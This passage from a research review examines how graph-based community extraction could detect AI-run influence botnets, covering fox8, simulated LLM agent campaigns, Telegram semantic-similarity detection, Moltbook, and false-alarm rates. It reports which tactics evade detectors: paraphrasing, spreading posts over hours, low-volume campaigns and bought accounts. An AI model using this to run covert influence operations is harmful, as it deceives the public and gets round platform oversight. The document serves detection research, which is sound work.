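The best-known early case, fox8, did leave a cluster. Yang and Menczer (2023) first described this network of 1,140 Twitter accounts, which posted text from ChatGPT, in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. Newer evidence is more mixed, and comes mostly from simulations and from artificial campaigns that researchers planted in real data. None of these studies ran community extraction, so only the ties they report are relevant to it.

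### The follow ties of fox8

Yang and Menczer found fox8 because its operator was careless. ChatGPT refused some requests, and the accounts posted the refusals. A search for the phrase "as an ai language model" returned 9,112 accounts, most of them apparently people quoting ChatGPT. But some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites, so the researchers collected every account that linked to them. They looked at the follow graph only after they had found the network through these links.

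An average fox8 account had 74 followers, about 14 of them in the network, and followed 140 accounts, about 13 of them in the network. If each follow counts as a tie, the network's conductance was about 0.87, so a search for well-separated groups would probably have missed it. Extraction had a stronger signal, because about 1.2% of the possible follows within the network existed, while an account that follows 140 others at random on a platform of 300 million has less than a one-in-a-million chance of following any particular one. Many ordinary groups of friends would also be much denser than chance predicts.

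Seed expansion from a known fox8 account would have worked better through the account's followers than through the accounts it followed, because nearly one in five followers belonged to the network, compared with fewer than one in ten of the accounts followed.

The number of followers each account had inside the network varied little, with a standard deviation of about 5. Follower counts on real platforms are much more uneven. If every possible follow within fox8 had been equally likely, the standard deviation would have been about 3.7, so the operator's software may have assigned follows more or less at random. In this respect, the network looked more like a group in the stochastic block model than a circle of friends.

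Methods that judge accounts one at a time did badly. Botometer, a widely used bot detector that predates ChatGPT, had a recall of almost zero. A detector based on OpenAI's text classifier reached an F1 score of 0.84 on a dataset in which half the accounts were fox8 bots, but then flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. In a 2026 reanalysis, Ariyarathne and colleagues found that the fox8 accounts behaved very similarly to one another, although they changed what they posted more than human accounts did.

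Yang and Menczer suspect that a simple random program decided whether a fox8 account posted, replied or reposted, and that ChatGPT only wrote the text. In a fully AI-run account, the model would also choose whom to follow and repost.

### The ties agents choose

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, let language models make those choices on a simulated platform modelled on X. Ten campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 agents played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. All 50 used the same open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave the campaign agents three levels of shared information and ran each level three times, for 50 rounds:

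- **Goal only.** Each agent knew the objective but not who else was working on it.
- **Known teammates.** Each agent also had the names of the other nine.
- **Joint planning.** Every five rounds, the agents also reviewed their results and proposed tactics, which a separate agent merged into a common plan.

| | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of comments and reposts within the group | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | not given |
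| Share of reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Share of comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% | – |
| Similarity of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | about 0.62 |
| Overlap in the posts they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Knowing only their teammates' names made the agents almost as tight a group as planning together did. Several agents' stated reason for reposting something was that teammates had already done so, which suggests how the group became so tight.

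The study did not test whether a detection method could find the group, but the shares of reposts and follows that went to teammates suggest how clearly it would stand out. A campaign agent had 9 teammates and 40 ordinary agents to choose from, so without any preference about 18% of its reposts would have gone to teammates. When 82% did, it reposted a given teammate about 20 times as often as a given ordinary agent, and at 96% about 100 times as often. Follows were much less selective. Between 27% and 35% went to teammates, so an agent was only 1.6 to 2.4 times as likely to follow a given teammate as a given ordinary agent. The group would therefore have stood out much more clearly in the repost graph than in the follow graph. The preference for following teammates was about as strong as the hidden group's preference for its own members in the simulated graph of 12,000 accounts, on which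 a PageRank sweep returned more than twice as many accounts as the group contained.

The campaign also had more boundary ties when it was better organised. Ordinary agents reposted each campaign post 0.75 times on average when the campaign agents knew only the goal, and 1.19 times when those agents planned together.

Such a group would probably form less easily on a real platform than these results suggest. The campaign agents made up a fifth of all accounts, and each agent received up to 100 recommended posts per round, half of them from agents it didn't follow. The secret hashtag also let agents recognize their teammates even when the prompt didn't name them. Among a million accounts, ten agents who knew only the goal might never find each other. Orlando and colleagues stress that the agents had no guidelines for coordinating, but according to their appendix, the prompt that named the teammates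 included explicit instructions to coordinate. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results, but includes no figures.

### Detectors trained on labelled accounts

Most tests of graph-based detection on AI-run accounts use graph neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and classify an account by its own features and those of the accounts it has ties to. They can flag a bot that belongs to no group, so we can infer little from their accuracy about whether there is a cluster.

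Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BotSim*, created one of the first simulated botnets run by language models. Detectors that worked on older bots did worse on it. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, trained several kinds of detector on labelled Twitter accounts from before such botnets, then tested them on the BotSim accounts. A detector that used only text was right 51% of the time, while the best graph neural network was right 90%.

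The BotSim accounts were easy to classify because their ties were so unlike people's. In BotSim and two other simulated botnets, most accounts were isolated, and fewer than 2% of pairs had any path between them. A classifier can learn that such accounts are suspicious, but extraction would have found almost nothing.

Bu and colleagues then trained a model to form ties in patterns closer to those of human users. On the resulting botnet of 1,000 accounts, the same neural network's accuracy fell to between 70% and 72%. The new bots formed dense communities with sparser ties between them, which could make extraction easier. A local community detection algorithm could in principle extract these communities one by one, but nothing in their ties would mark them as fake.

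This test was also easier than a real search. Half the accounts in the dataset were bots, and the paper describes follows among the bots but none between bots and people. A botnet with no links to people, known as attack edges, is separate from the rest of the graph, so even a search for connected components would isolate it. The results table gives identical figures for two botnets in several places, which may be a copying error, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

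Other work supports the idea that ties can reveal accounts whose text looks human. Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, built a simulated network and found that both its ties and its language differed from those of real bots and real people. *CSC* (2026) presents a bot detector that looks for accounts whose fluent text conflicts with their profile or their place in the graph. But if simulated ties are unrealistic, a detector that works on simulated networks may not work on a real campaign.

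### Ties based on meaning

If the accounts in a campaign avoid interacting with each other, a search has to rely on what they post. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested whether this still works when a language model words every post differently. They collected 1,074,018 messages from March to August 2025 from 195 public Telegram channels, which broadcast to subscribers and forward each other's posts. About a fifth of the messages concern the conflicts between Israel and Gaza or Israel and Iran.

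The researchers added artificial campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to this data, so they knew which channels belonged to a campaign. Each artificial channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four posts a day that pushed an invented story, for example about a fictitious relief group. In some of the 20 designs, every channel posted the same text, while in others each channel paraphrased it, retold it in its own voice or wrote in a different language. The channels posted either within five minutes of each other or over six hours. The researchers generated each campaign three times, with different text and different cover channels.

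Their most successful detector compared meanings. A language model converts each post into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two posts with embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a||b|),

which is 1 when the two lists are proportional. The embedding model was trained on many languages, so a Russian post can match its English translation. Two posts counted as a match if their similarity was at least 0.85 and they appeared within six hours of each other. The weight of a tie between two channels was the number of matches, corrected for their numbers of original posts with the usual square-root formula for coordination graphs. A channel's score was the sum of its five strongest ties.

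The table shows six of the designs, all with ten channels. The middle columns give the AUC.

| Campaign | Identical text | Synchrony | Meaning | Precision in the top ten, by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Own voice, over six hours, during the Iran–Israel war | 0.36 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
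| Paraphrased vague claims, over six hours, one a day | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Vague claims in own voice, over six hours, one a day | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

Paraphrasing defeated the search for identical text. Synchrony detection, which looks for channels that post in the same two-minute periods unusually often, had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 when posts came within five minutes, but 0.42 to 0.54 when they were spread over six hours. A search for shared links worked perfectly when the campaign posts contained a link and was useless otherwise. A fourth detector, based on overlapping words, did fairly well on many paraphrased campaigns, but its AUC fell to 0.63 when there were only five channels.

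Comparing meanings worked on every campaign with four posts a day, including those in two languages. It failed on the quiet campaigns despite an AUC of 0.94, because about 12 of the 195 real channels still ranked above a typical campaign channel, enough to fill the top ten. For the quiet campaign in which each channel used its own voice, precision in the top ten was 0.03, slightly worse than the 0.05 expected from picking channels at random.

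A rough calculation shows why the quiet campaigns disappeared. Suppose each campaign post matches one post by every other campaign channel, and the cover posts match nothing. With four campaign posts out of 14 a day, each tie has a weight of 4/14, or 0.29, and a channel's score, the sum of its five strongest ties, is 1.43. With one campaign post out of 11, the score is 0.45. During a calm week, the median score of the real channels was 0.14, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44. Channels in the louder campaign therefore score about ten times the median, while those in the quiet one score about the same as the most similar real channels.

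The real channels that scored high were not a random sample. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign channels and counted the real ones it flagged. For campaigns with four posts a day, comparing meanings flagged at most 0.3%. For the quiet campaign in which each channel used its own voice, it flagged 16.6%, or about 32 real channels for every eight campaign channels caught. The rates depended on political perspective:

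| Perspective of the real channels | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Iran and its allies | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

The detector based on overlapping words had a different bias. During the war, it flagged 8% of the Palestinian or Arab channels and 62.5% of the Israeli ones, though that was only five of eight. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the errors to similarities among channels in a group. For instance, aggregators relay reports from the same news agencies, and state-aligned outlets echo each other.

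### Would extraction have found these campaigns?

Antonakaki and Ioannidis ranked channels individually and did not look for groups, so their results don't show how well extraction would have worked. It would probably have worked for the campaigns with four posts a day. By the same rough calculation, any two campaign channels would have a tie of weight 0.29, while a typical real channel's five strongest ties average about 0.03.

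Extraction might do better than the ranking on the quiet campaigns. The ranking uses only five of each channel's nine ties to the rest of the campaign, and it doesn't measure whether a channel's closest matches also resemble each other. An aggregator that copies from five outlets covering different subjects could therefore score as high as a campaign channel, even though the five outlets have nothing in common and all 45 pairs in a ten-channel campaign are alike. Extraction would take that difference into account. Iannucci and colleagues' work on coordination graphs also shows that a group can be detectable when the evidence for each pair is weak.

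But aggregators that relay the same agencies would also resemble each other, and extraction could return them first. The error rates suggest that the data contain such groups. Only a direct test could show whether extraction would return a quiet campaign before these groups. The test would be fairly simple to run, because Antonakaki and Ioannidis have released their campaign labels and detector code.

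Good results on this data wouldn't show that extraction works on a whole platform. The campaigns made up between 2.5% and 9% of all channels, far more than a coordinated network would on a large platform. They also followed a fixed plan for two weeks and didn't react to detection. However, the 195 channels cover similar subjects, so they might be more likely than an average channel elsewhere to resemble a campaign by chance.

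### When ordinary accounts also use language models

In a second test from the same study, language models wrote almost everything. Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated the Telegram channels by replaying the real posts of 20 state-affiliated channels and having a language model play another 100. The simulation was realistic in some ways. Its daily number of posts about the conflict had a correlation of 0.86 with the real number, and volume rose when the war began, although nobody had told the agents about it.

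Every detector failed in this setting. Comparing meanings had an AUC of about 0.6, although it had found the same kind of paraphrased campaign perfectly in the real data. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it also had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

The main reason was that the simulated channels were too similar. All the agents reacted to the same news and used the same model, so they often wrote posts with nearly the same meaning. With no campaign present, the median simulated channel had a similarity score of 6.1, about 40 times the median for the real channels. Scores can be this high because one post can match several posts by another channel. The campaign channels also published more cover posts, about 45 a day instead of ten. By the earlier calculation, four campaign posts a day would add only about 0.4 to a channel's score.

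Extraction would very likely have failed on this graph too, because the campaign posts would add 0.08 to the tie between two campaign channels, while the ordinary channels' strongest ties averaged about 1.2. A graph of forwards or follows might still separate the campaign, but the study didn't test one.

In the simulation, campaigns could also persuade other channels. When some ordinary agents could see the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of them in each run began to repeat its story in their own words. None did when the campaign was hidden. Repeating the story creates ties to the campaign because the posts have similar meanings and appear within hours of each other. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that persuaded channels are among those most likely to be mistaken for campaign members.

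The figures support this only weakly. In each run with a paraphrased campaign, the detector flagged 11 of the 15 persuaded channels (73%), but it also flagged about half of the channels that never repeated the story. The effect might be clearer where ordinary channels are less alike. Extraction would have the same problem, because a channel that repeats the story often enough has as many ties to the group as a real member.

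Real platforms may look more like this simulation as more people use language models to write their posts. Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, is an extreme case. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 34.1% of messages in the platform's first three and a half days were exact copies of a few popular templates. A search for identical text would therefore flag many agents with no common operator.

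The ties on Moltbook are also unusually clustered. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes a network of 22,021 agents in which only 0.043% of possible ties exist, but the average clustering coefficient is 0.542. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports more clustering on Moltbook than in nearly all the human networks it compares, and higher modularity than in random graphs with the same degrees. ESSC compares groups with the same kind of random graph, so it would probably find many significant groups on Moltbook even without a campaign.

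In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) built a coordination graph from a month of activity by 11,874 Moltbook agents. They looked for bursts in which at least five agents commented or voted on the same post or comment within ten minutes, and linked all the agents in each burst to one another. The average burst around a post lasted four minutes and involved about nine agents. In the resulting graph, 97% of agents belonged to one connected component, so splitting the graph into components would return almost the whole platform as a single group. The average clustering coefficient was 0.61, partly because everyone in a burst was linked.

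Nobody knows how many of these agents worked together on purpose. Mukherjee and colleagues use Moltbook's spam markings as rough labels and warn that they may be wrong in both directions. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looks for agents with the same operator, using copied text, similar posting times, numbered names and replies to their own posts. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one of these signs, but only 20 showed three or more. The 20 included families of agents with nearly identical names, which someone trying to hide would presumably avoid.

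A larger simulation could provide the known membership that Moltbook lacks. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI-run campaigns on a platform with as many as 100,000 agents and records each agent's role, follows and posts. The paper measures how campaigns reach and influence ordinary agents but does not study how to detect them. The same records could be used to test extraction of a small campaign from a large follow graph, if the ordinary agents' ties and posts are about as varied as those of real people.

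## How can an extracted cluster be told apart from a genuine movement?

Many tight groups on social media consist of people who sincerely want the same thing. *Israel-Hamas War on X* identified 11 coordinated groups, with 541 accounts in all, among people posting about the war in late 2023. One group promoted accounts from the Ahmadiyya, a Muslim community, and another pasted the same appeal for satellite internet in Gaza. The researchers checked 191 posts that at least five members of the same group had reposted and judged 12 misleading, all of which came from only three groups.

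A dense group shows only that its accounts have ties to each other or behave alike, which can also be true of activists, fans, news relays and diaspora communities. Angry language doesn't identify the harmful groups either. The most toxic of the 11 groups had none of the 12 misleading posts. Five of those posts were in a group of eight accounts that promoted a fact-checking organisation and was less toxic than ordinary users.

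### Coordinated, inauthentic and AI-run

Calling a cluster an AI-run influence network makes three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that could support it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | The accounts follow a common plan | Matching links, text or timing; instructions to members | Anyone with public data, for the matches; the platform or an insider, for the instructions |
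| Inauthentic | The accounts mislead people about who is behind them | Login, device, registration and payment records | The platform; phone and payment companies |
| AI-run | A language model chooses most of the posts and actions | Requests to the model; the operator's software | The AI company, unless the operator runs the model privately |

Meta's term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" combines the first two claims. Di Marco and colleagues explain that it refers to accounts or other assets that work together to deceive, with fake accounts at the centre of the operation. They also point out that people can act alike without any plan, for example when a meme spreads or an event stirs strong emotions. Similar behaviour therefore does not even prove coordination.

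Any of the claims can be true without the others. The Ahmadiyya group apparently promoted its own community openly, and a clearly labelled weather bot may be AI-run without deceiving anyone. A harder case among the 11 groups involved accounts that pasted a Quaker lobbying organisation's call for a ceasefire. The campaign was genuine, but the accounts had almost no other original posts and reposted heavily. The researchers suspect a network of bots but couldn't confirm it.

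*Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes another mixture, which it calls cyborg propaganda. Verified people post messages that a central organiser has generated with AI. A check of their devices would find nothing wrong, because the accounts belong to real people. The accounts also wouldn't count as AI-run if each person decides what to post.

AI control is probably the hardest of the three to establish from outside. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would show only that a model wrote the posts, and many ordinary users also use models to write theirs.

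### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, 10,000 of them hostile, and a detector catches 80% of the hostile ones. The first false-alarm rate in the table is the highest that Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured for loud Telegram campaigns when they compared posts by meaning. The second comes from one quiet campaign.

| False-alarm rate | Hostile accounts flagged | Ordinary accounts flagged | Precision |
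|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 8,000 | about 300,000 | 2.6% |
| 16.6% | 8,000 | about 16.6 million | 0.05% |
| 0.008% | 8,000 | about 8,000 | 50% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.3% is too high when there are 9,999 ordinary accounts for every hostile one. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 12,000 ordinary accounts. Rates from 195 Telegram channels may not apply to a large platform, but the problem remains unless the true rate is far lower.

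### Judging whole clusters

Precision improves if the platform judges clusters instead of accounts. Suppose the hostile accounts form 100 networks of 100 accounts each, and extraction returns 20,000 clusters of that size, including all the hostile ones. If the 80% detection rate and 0.3% false-alarm rate apply to clusters, the platform flags 80 hostile clusters and about 60 innocent ones, for a precision of 57%. At a false-alarm rate of 16.6%, it flags about 3,300 innocent clusters, and precision falls to 2.4%.

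The improvement comes from leaving most accounts unassigned. Partitioning the whole platform into groups of 100 would produce a million groups, one in 10,000 of them hostile, and precision would fall back to 2.6%.

Clusters also let an investigator combine evidence from many accounts, but members of an innocent cluster are grouped because they behave alike, so the detector tends to make the same mistake about all of them. Suppose the platform flags a cluster when the detector flags at least half of its 100 members. If errors were independent, an innocent cluster would reach that threshold less than once in a trillion times, even if the detector wrongly flagged 16.6% of innocent accounts. But if it flagged five in eight members of some community, as the word-overlap detector did with Israeli channels during the war, nearly every cluster from that community would reach the threshold.

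A mistake about a cluster harms every member. If a platform judges accounts one by one with a 0.3% false-alarm rate, a club of 100 people has about a one-in-four chance of losing anyone, and when it does, it usually loses only one member. Judging the club as a single cluster at the same rate creates a 0.3% chance that all 100 lose their accounts. The average loss is the same, but wrongly removing the whole cluster leaves no member on the platform to vouch for the others.

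Even if a platform correctly identifies a cluster as an influence network, acting on it can harm innocent people when the cluster includes some of the network's real followers, so the platform would need to check members individually before suspending them.

### Testing the cluster itself

The result of a significance test, such as the one in ESSC, depends on which random model it uses. Iannucci and colleagues used four random models to classify detection as easy, hard or impossible. All four gave the same result for only 22% of the graphs based on a single trace, and for 65% of the operations when the researchers combined the traces.

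One way to check a random model is to apply it to accounts believed to be ordinary, whose scores should average zero. In almost every graph, the two simplest models gave these accounts scores above zero because they counted daily routines and quick reactions to news as signs of coordination. An investigator could run this check before trusting a low p-value for a suspicious cluster.

A cluster should also survive small changes to the graph. An investigator could delete a random 5% of the ties, extract the cluster again, and repeat this 100 times. Accounts that reappear nearly every time are probably at the core of the group, while those that reappear half the time may only be on its edge. The investigator could also change a setting, such as the time window. Weber and Neumann's results for 15-minute and one-day windows had only 7% of their accounts in common. The two windows may pick up different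 kinds of coordination, but so little overlap is a reason not to accuse anyone based on one result.

Families and sports clubs form stable clusters, so stability doesn't show that a cluster is fake. How the accounts change over time may be more revealing. Ariyarathne and colleagues turn each account's activity into a string of symbols for actions such as posting, reposting and pausing. They cut the string into short segments and measure how much each one differs from everything before it. Ordinary accounts usually change moderately, while some bots barely change and others change drastically. Accounts in the same campaign tend to change in very similar ways.

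This check has limits because some operations in the data were hard to tell from ordinary accounts. Ariyarathne and colleagues note that detection is especially difficult when campaigns employ real people. The fox8 bots also had a pattern of actions much like that of human users.

An account's history could also help separate a campaign from the people it has persuaded. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at an account's past, its changing position in the network and the direction of influence. In their simulation, most of the channels that repeated a campaign's story followed one of the campaign's channels, and they repeated the story within a day of seeing it. A persuaded account would typically have a history of unrelated posts and pick up the story after others had started it. But an operator could imitate the history of unrelated posts by buying old accounts.

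### Evidence from outside the graph

The most useful evidence doesn't depend on the ties that produced the cluster. In the illustration, the platform had flagged 80 hostile clusters and 60 innocent ones. Suppose that many accounts share devices in half of the hostile clusters but in only one in 100 innocent ones. If the platform acted only on clusters with shared devices, it would act on 40 hostile clusters and, on average, fewer than one innocent one. Precision would rise from 57% to more than 98%, but the platform would miss the other 40 hostile clusters. Running a second algorithm on the same posts would add much less, because a news relay that caused an error in the first would probably cause the same error in the second.

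Platforms hold most of the evidence about whether one operator runs a cluster, including the phone numbers or email addresses used to register the accounts. They may also have payment records if the accounts bought advertising or subscriptions. Otherwise, those records would be with payment companies or whoever sold the accounts. None of this evidence is conclusive, because colleagues in an office may share an internet address and a careful operator can give each account a separate one.

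Outside researchers have a different advantage, because they can compare activity across platforms. DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, recalls that its evidence sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes didn't.

People then have to weigh the evidence, and reviewing all the flagged clusters takes far less time than reviewing all the flagged accounts. Cao and colleagues estimated that Tuenti's staff would need about ten seconds per account, but a convincing AI-run account might take five minutes. At five minutes each, one person would need about 13 years to review the 308,000 accounts flagged at the 0.3% rate. Spending a full working day on each of the 140 flagged clusters would take about seven months.

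Review can remove weak accusations before anyone acts on them. During the 2020 US election, the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent 15 relevant tips to the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that DiResta helped run. The researchers thought only nine were worth raising with a platform. The platforms made their own decisions and ignored some of what the project sent.

### What researchers can get in 2026

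Outside researchers have lost much of the data they once used. X withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to data. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that this requirement applies to services that a tenth of the EU's population visits each month, and that the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026. A platform that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

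The law gives researchers two ways to get data. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data and is open to researchers at non-profit organisations, according to *Researchers' access to data*, a guide from the Romanian regulator ANCOM. This data could be enough to build a coordination graph, though platforms and researchers disagree about what counts as public. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which might include the login and device records needed to check a cluster.

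The second route is much harder. Applicants must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks in the EU and publish their results free of charge, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports further conditions from a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Researchers must keep data strictly secure, have no commercial interests and apply separately for each platform. The separate applications are a serious obstacle to following a network across platforms.

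Researchers outside the EU can apply, but a network aimed only at American or British voters might not count as a risk to the EU. The regulator in the platform's home country makes the final decision. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

The process for requesting non-public data began in October 2025. By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests, but none had obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Weller said that regulators had still not approved any requests. Access to X's data may improve, because in July the Commission accepted the company's plan for meeting its transparency and data-access obligations. X has six months to carry out the plan (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

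An outside researcher can extract a suspicious cluster from public data, but usually has to rely on the platform to say whether the accounts in the cluster share devices or logins.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The main argument for acting early is that campaigns can be short. The Chinese-language accounts that Ichikawa and colleagues flagged on X were typically active for less than two days. A careful investigation of a pre-election campaign might not finish until after the vote. Waiting also gives fake accounts time to win real followers, and some operators may never leave the evidence that an investigator is waiting for.

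A platform can act early without suspending accounts, for example by pausing recommendations of a cluster's posts for a few days or by asking its members to confirm a phone number. Mistakes would then do less harm, although a real protest movement could still lose its audience when it most needed one.

Acting on coordination alone may also achieve little. *Israel-Hamas War on X* simulated removing the 30 accounts that had most often reposted the 12 misleading posts, which eliminated 37% of the coordinated groups' reposts of those posts. It then simulated removing the 30 accounts that had reposted the most across all 191 posts, regardless of which posts were misleading. This eliminated far fewer of the misleading reposts, and every misleading post kept some coordinated support. The most active accounts were mainly spreading advocacy.

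The argument for waiting is that plausible accusations can turn out to be unsupported. Earlier research suggested that influence operations from different countries coordinated with each other on Twitter, but a 2025 re-examination by Pantè and colleagues, cited by Iannucci and colleagues, added ordinary accounts for comparison and found no statistical evidence of this. Even an operator who admits using AI agents may dispute the accusation, as IntelEye did when it described its accounts as defensive research.

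Platforms should therefore have independent evidence before they suspend a whole cluster or publicly blame a government for it, even if they limit its reach sooner. In October 2026, a false accusation spread quickly after Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex. Posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Donald Trump, Germany's AfD party and Britain's Reform UK, and six of these posts drew 6.3 million views. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traces much of the story to a chart of automated web traffic from Yandex's network. Most of that traffic comes from the company's search engine, not from social media accounts.

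Graphika, a company that maps online communities, found no notable drop in activity in any of the groups named in the posts. AfD-related accounts published 40,365 posts on the Sunday after the strikes began, 4% fewer than a week earlier, while their Sunday totals had recently risen or fallen by as much as 38%. The accounts had not fallen silent, so the claim that they had was no evidence that Russia ran them. This doesn't prove that all the accounts were genuine, because a Russian operator could have used servers elsewhere.
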